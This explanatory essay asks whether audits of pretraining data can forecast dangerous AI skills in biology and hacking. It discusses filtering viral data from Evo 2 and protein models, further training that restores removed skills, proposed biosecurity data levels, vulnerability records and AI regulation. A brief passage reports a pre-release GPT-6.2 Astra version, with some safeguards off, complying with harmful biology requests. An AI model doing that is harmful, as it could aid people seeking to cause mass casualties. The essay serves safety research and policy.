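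Further training can add a skill that has no source in the pretraining data. Dubiński and colleagues showed this with a small network with randomly chosen weights, which turned four whole numbers into four others by a rule that could not have appeared on the web. They asked a language model to predict the network's output. Before this further training, only three of its 3,000 answers had the right format. After training on 50,000 examples, its predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the output.

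A company could keep up with such changes by repeating the audit for every dataset it adds after pretraining. This is harder with reinforcement learning because the model produces much of its own training material, so the auditor would need to examine the tasks and what earns a reward. An auditor can't check in advance what users will do with an open-weight model, but can measure how much extra training it takes to add a skill, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their filtered biology models.

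### How much could a better audit catch?

An auditor with unlimited computing power could train a copy of the model on the same data and test it. In principle, this would catch any skill that comes from the pretraining data, provided that someone thinks to test for it. The table lists the routes roughly from easiest to hardest to catch.

| How the skill arises | Could a better audit catch it? | What the auditor would need |
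|---|---|---|
| Matching without links | Yes, at least roughly | A small set of matched items |
| Subliminal learning | Often | A record of which models supplied text or probabilities |
| Scattered clues | Yes, for facts chosen in advance | Tests on many documents together |
| A skill missing from the list | Only after someone names it | Several independent lists |
| Combination, tools or later training | Not from the pretraining data alone | The tools and data that the model will get later |

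An auditor should allow for these gaps when an audit finds nothing. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of learning a certain sensitive skill, and that the audit has the same invented error rates as before, catching 80% of skills that come from visible pairings and raising false alarms 5% of the time. If visible pairings were the only route, a clean result would lower the chance of the skill from 10% to 2.3%. If 30% of such skills arose by routes that the audit can't detect, it would catch only 56% of them overall, and the chance after a clean result would be

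$$\frac{0.10\times 0.44}{0.10\times 0.44+0.90\times 0.95}\approx 4.9\%$$

Nobody has measured what share of skills really arises without a visible pairing.

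## Could audits warn of weapons or hacking skills, and who could do them?

In the privacy cases, one item in a pair answers a question about the other, as when a caption names the place in a photograph. Governments and AI companies worry more about skills that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. Some of the data behind those skills is paired in the same way, but causing a catastrophe would take many steps, and no single pairing teaches all of them.

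### Genes and what they do

A genetic sequence is a string of letters that describes a stretch of DNA or the building blocks of a protein. A model trained only on sequences learns which strings are typical. Similarly, a model trained on photographs without captions could learn what harbours look like but not which one is in Piran.

Other records state what a gene or protein does. A laboratory might change a gene, measure the effect and publish the altered sequence with the measurement. The measurement labels the sequence as a caption labels a photograph. Scientists mostly do this to understand diseases and develop treatments, so the pairing is incidental unless someone made the measurements to train an AI model.

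Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) consider these linked records more worrying than bare sequences because the records show directly how a pathogen (a disease-causing organism) behaves. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, they argue that this is hard to work out from genes alone because cells and whole organisms are so complex and noisy.

They describe this as an assumption and give a reason to doubt it: several models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone. Evolution probably explains this. Organisms with badly damaged genes tend to die out, so the sequences in a database come mostly from viable organisms. This is a form of incidental supervision, and an auditor who counted only records with laboratory measurements would miss it.

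### The viruses left out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learned to predict the next letter of DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained its largest version, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters from every branch of life (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). For safety, they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi.

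They then tested Evo 2 on the excluded viruses, and it predicted their sequences poorly. Its scores for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked, and its attempts to produce such proteins were close to random. It was still good at predicting which changes to human genes cause disease. But the team did not train a second Evo 2 with the viruses included, so nobody knows how much the exclusion reduced the model's performance.

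In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training could restore Evo 2's missing ability. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the training made the model better at predicting sequences from human viruses, including ones it had not seen. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) also concluded, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, that leaving out data is not a sufficient safeguard by itself. In Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update published a year after the model's release, the developers say they expect to need more safety work as such models improve.

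*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) provided the missing comparison for a different kind of model. It compared protein models trained with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting viral proteins and about equally good at predicting others.

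On viral proteins, the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. In a test of predicting how changes to a protein would affect it, going from the smallest model to the largest improved the filtered models only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones (uncertainty range 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the figure was 99%.

In the PaLM study, by contrast, removing translations hurt the larger model proportionally less. The results probably differ because a model learns little about viral proteins from those of other organisms, while related languages can partly make up for missing translations. So an auditor can't assume that larger models always depend less on a particular kind of data. But Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

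They also found that further training on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost ability at modest cost. This matters for policy because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason it is safe to release a model's weights, as AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) points out. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, and several of its researchers worked on the study.) An audit of an open-weight model's pretraining data can therefore forecast only what the model can do on the day of its release. To forecast what it could do a month later, an auditor would also have to consider what data other people can get.

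Some developers already use counts of their training data to assess risk. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the creators of a model of viral proteins judged its risk to be low partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. This small data audit is a sensible start, but a percentage can mislead if the dataset is large. In the tests of whether CLIP models recognised actors, the number of photographs of a person seemed to matter more than their share of the data.

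### Grading biological data by risk

If adding back removed data can restore a skill, one response is to control that data. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers data that could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which is roughly what Evo 2's developers left out. The three higher levels mostly cover records that link pathogens' genes or proteins to their behaviour, with stricter restrictions as the possible harm to people increases.

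The proposal would keep the most sensitive data in secure research environments. Scientists would send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and only checked results would come out. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way, although those systems were not designed for training large AI models. The proposal focuses on new data because data that is already public would be very hard to withdraw.

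More than 100 researchers endorsed some form of control on biological data after a 2025 conference that marked 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the case in *Science*. The scope of such controls is unsettled. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, asks whether protecting data on human pathogens would be enough or whether controls would have to extend to other biological data.

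Each level is a forecast that a certain kind of data will teach a model a certain kind of skill. The proposal describes the levels as hypotheses and calls for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure the effect.

The grading also suggests a way to forecast without seeing any company's training data. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) summarises a report by the US National Academies that treats biological data as the leading indicator of new AI capabilities. The report found that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. If a skill depends on scarce data, a forecaster can watch for laboratories that plan to produce that data. This wouldn't work for photo geolocation, because holidaymakers produce the data every day.

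### Software flaws and their fixes

When programmers fix a security flaw in public software, the project usually keeps the old code, the new code and a note about the change. The flaw often also has a public record with an identification number, a description, a list of affected versions and a link to the fix. CVE, the best-known catalogue of such records, added more than 40,000 in 2025.

Suppose a photo program crashes when a file name is too long. The record describes the problem, and the fix adds a line that checks the length. A model can predict that line better if it has learned to connect the description with the faulty code. It may then recognise a missing check in a program it has never seen.

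Administrators need these records to decide what to update, and programmers use them to avoid repeating other people's mistakes. Nobody writes them to teach AI models, but a model that learns from them can help both attackers and defenders, since the owner of a program has to find a flaw before fixing it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that new AI capabilities have increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. A developer who removed the records from the training data to hinder attackers would also make the model less useful to defenders.

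These pairings are unusually easy to count, because an auditor can search for the identification numbers. But the count would miss fixes that nobody marked as security-related. It would also be a poor guide to what a model could learn without the records, since the model could learn many of the same things from ordinary bug fixes. Kimi K3.1 Pro could still exploit most of the flaws in Moonshot's test after the company removed security material from the model's later training.

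### One answer or many steps?

Recognising a kind of flaw, or predicting a protein's properties from its sequence, is fairly similar to naming the place in a photograph. Each task has an input and a correct answer, and the data contains many examples of both, so an audit could plausibly forecast such a skill.

Serious misuse is a project. Someone has to plan it, do practical work, notice mistakes and correct them. If a project has $n$ steps, a model gets step $i$ right with probability $p_i$, and any mistake ruins the whole, then the chance of success is

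$$P=p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n$$

provided that mistakes at different steps are unrelated. With ten steps and an 80% chance of getting each one right, the project succeeds 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. A model might improve that much by becoming better at reasoning and checking its work in general. No pairing about weapons or hacking would account for the change, so an audit that counted such pairings would give no warning of it.

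By the same formula, a pairing could matter a great deal if it taught a step the model almost always gets wrong. If the model has a 1% chance of getting one of the ten steps right, the project will succeed at most 1% of the time, however good the model is at the other nine. Audits should therefore be most useful where a project depends on scarce specialist data, which may be true of some biology but is less true of hacking.

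Real projects allow second attempts, and people can do the steps that a model can't, so the formula overestimates how much protection one weak step gives. Forecasters also need a test whose results they can predict. They can use photographs with known locations for geolocation, but they have to use safe substitutes for biology, and Maiwald and colleagues write that no benchmark yet connects scores like theirs with the risk of real harm.

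### Who can see the data?

Usually only the developer can inspect a leading model's training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* illustrates the problem by contrast with Evo 2, whose developers published their dataset, so anyone can check what they left out. If a company or government keeps its biological data secret, outsiders cannot easily judge what a model may have learned from it.

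Outside experts are more likely to get access to the finished model. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before the public release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused one set of harmful biology requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. (Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout.)

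A data audit would probably not have found that problem, which concerned what the model was willing to do. But if SecureBio had found an unexpected skill, OpenAI could not have removed its source without repeating much of the training.

### What do laws and company policies require?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary covers the types of data, their approximate size, the names of large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most content. The summary is meant largely to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. It could show that a model trained on video and program code, but not how often faces appeared with names.

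Developers must also keep more detailed records of where their data came from and how they filtered it, and the EU's AI Office can ask for these. The records give the office a better starting point for an audit than the public has, but they don't have to include counts of pairings.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of generative AI must post a general description of their datasets, including the sources, the kinds of data, a rough number of items, and whether the data contains personal information. Like the EU summary, the description does not cover which things occur together in the data.

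Neither law requires a forecast of capabilities from the training data. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. They can base this estimate on general trends in AI, without inspecting a dataset.

In their 2025 safety frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tested trained models against them. Google DeepMind planned tests to give early warning as a model approached a threshold. Anthropic included informal forecasts of how much further training might raise a model's scores before the next round of testing. Both methods start with an existing model. None of the three frameworks required a forecast from the pretraining data before training began. Companies have since revised their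 frameworks, so this may have changed.

### What have outside audits found?

Outsiders have inspected some open datasets of images and text. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a list of nearly 6 billion captioned web images, for child sexual abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected cases using automated filters and digital fingerprints of known illegal images, and outside child-protection organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset, then published a cleaned version in August 2024.

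The search did not require anyone to look through billions of pictures. Confirming the matches was harder, because a person has to do it and only a few organisations may legally handle such material. The audit came about 21 months after the dataset's release, when developers had already trained image generators on it. Open data lets outsiders audit a dataset, but does not ensure that they will do so before developers train on it.

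Abeba Birhane and colleagues compared captions from LAION-400M and a later LAION dataset of 2 billion pairs. The rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger set. Findings from an audit of a small early dataset may therefore not hold for a larger version, even if the same people built both in much the same way.

These audits, like the privacy audit of DataComp's images, looked for material that should not have been there. Finding such material is easier than forecasting a skill, because each item is a problem by itself. To forecast a skill, an auditor has to work out what a model might learn from millions of individually harmless items, such as captioned holiday photos.

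The Singapore Consensus treats this as an open research question. It recommends studying how the contents of pretraining data shape a model's behaviour, and lists predicting what data a model needs to learn a particular behaviour as a research frontier. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows which capabilities developers can control by choosing the data, and that the experiments are expensive, slow and prone to error. A more practical suggestion is that competing companies share filters for content such as instructions for making biological weapons, because no developer benefits from having it in the training data. As a research agenda, the document does not commit anyone to doing this.

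### Objections

The most obvious objection to audits is the staff time they take. The audit in the earlier face and voice example needed little computing but 19 weeks of staff time. A company that releases a new model every few months may not want to wait. It could reduce the delay by counting pairings while it collects the data, and by reusing the results for later models trained on mostly the same data. The dose trials would still take time, especially if several pairings looked dangerous.

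Companies also regard their training data as a trade secret, as Elon Musk's xAI argued in a December 2025 lawsuit against California's law. But an auditor could run programs on the company's computers and take away only the counts, as in a secure research environment. The Singapore Consensus describes a similar arrangement for testing models, in which testers can't copy the model and the company can't see the exact tests. In a data audit, someone would also have to verify that the company had shown the auditor the real dataset.

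A third worry is that an audit identifying the data behind a dangerous skill could also show malicious readers what to collect. Maiwald and colleagues recognised that their conclusion might be hazardous, so they withheld their models, the removed data and the code for the further training. Auditors could similarly publish their methods and forecasts but keep the lists of documents confidential. Confidentiality works less well for the Biosecurity Data Levels, because scientists can't follow the rules without knowing what data they cover. Access to that data has to be controlled instead.

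The objection that seems hardest to answer is that controls would deprive models of useful skills. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* lists biosafety concerns among the constraints that have limited the use of language models in virology. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that the proposed levels of control might have restricted much of the urgently needed early research on the virus.

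Supporters reply that the restrictions would be narrow. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that they want most biological data to stay open, and Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That exemption would help only if officials recognised the outbreak quickly, and they are least likely to be sure in the first weeks of a new disease.

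A company would not have to remove data after an audit, however. If it forecast that its model would become good at finding software flaws, it could keep the data and give defenders access to the model first, so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. A forecast made before training would give the company months to arrange this, compared with the three weeks SecureBio had.
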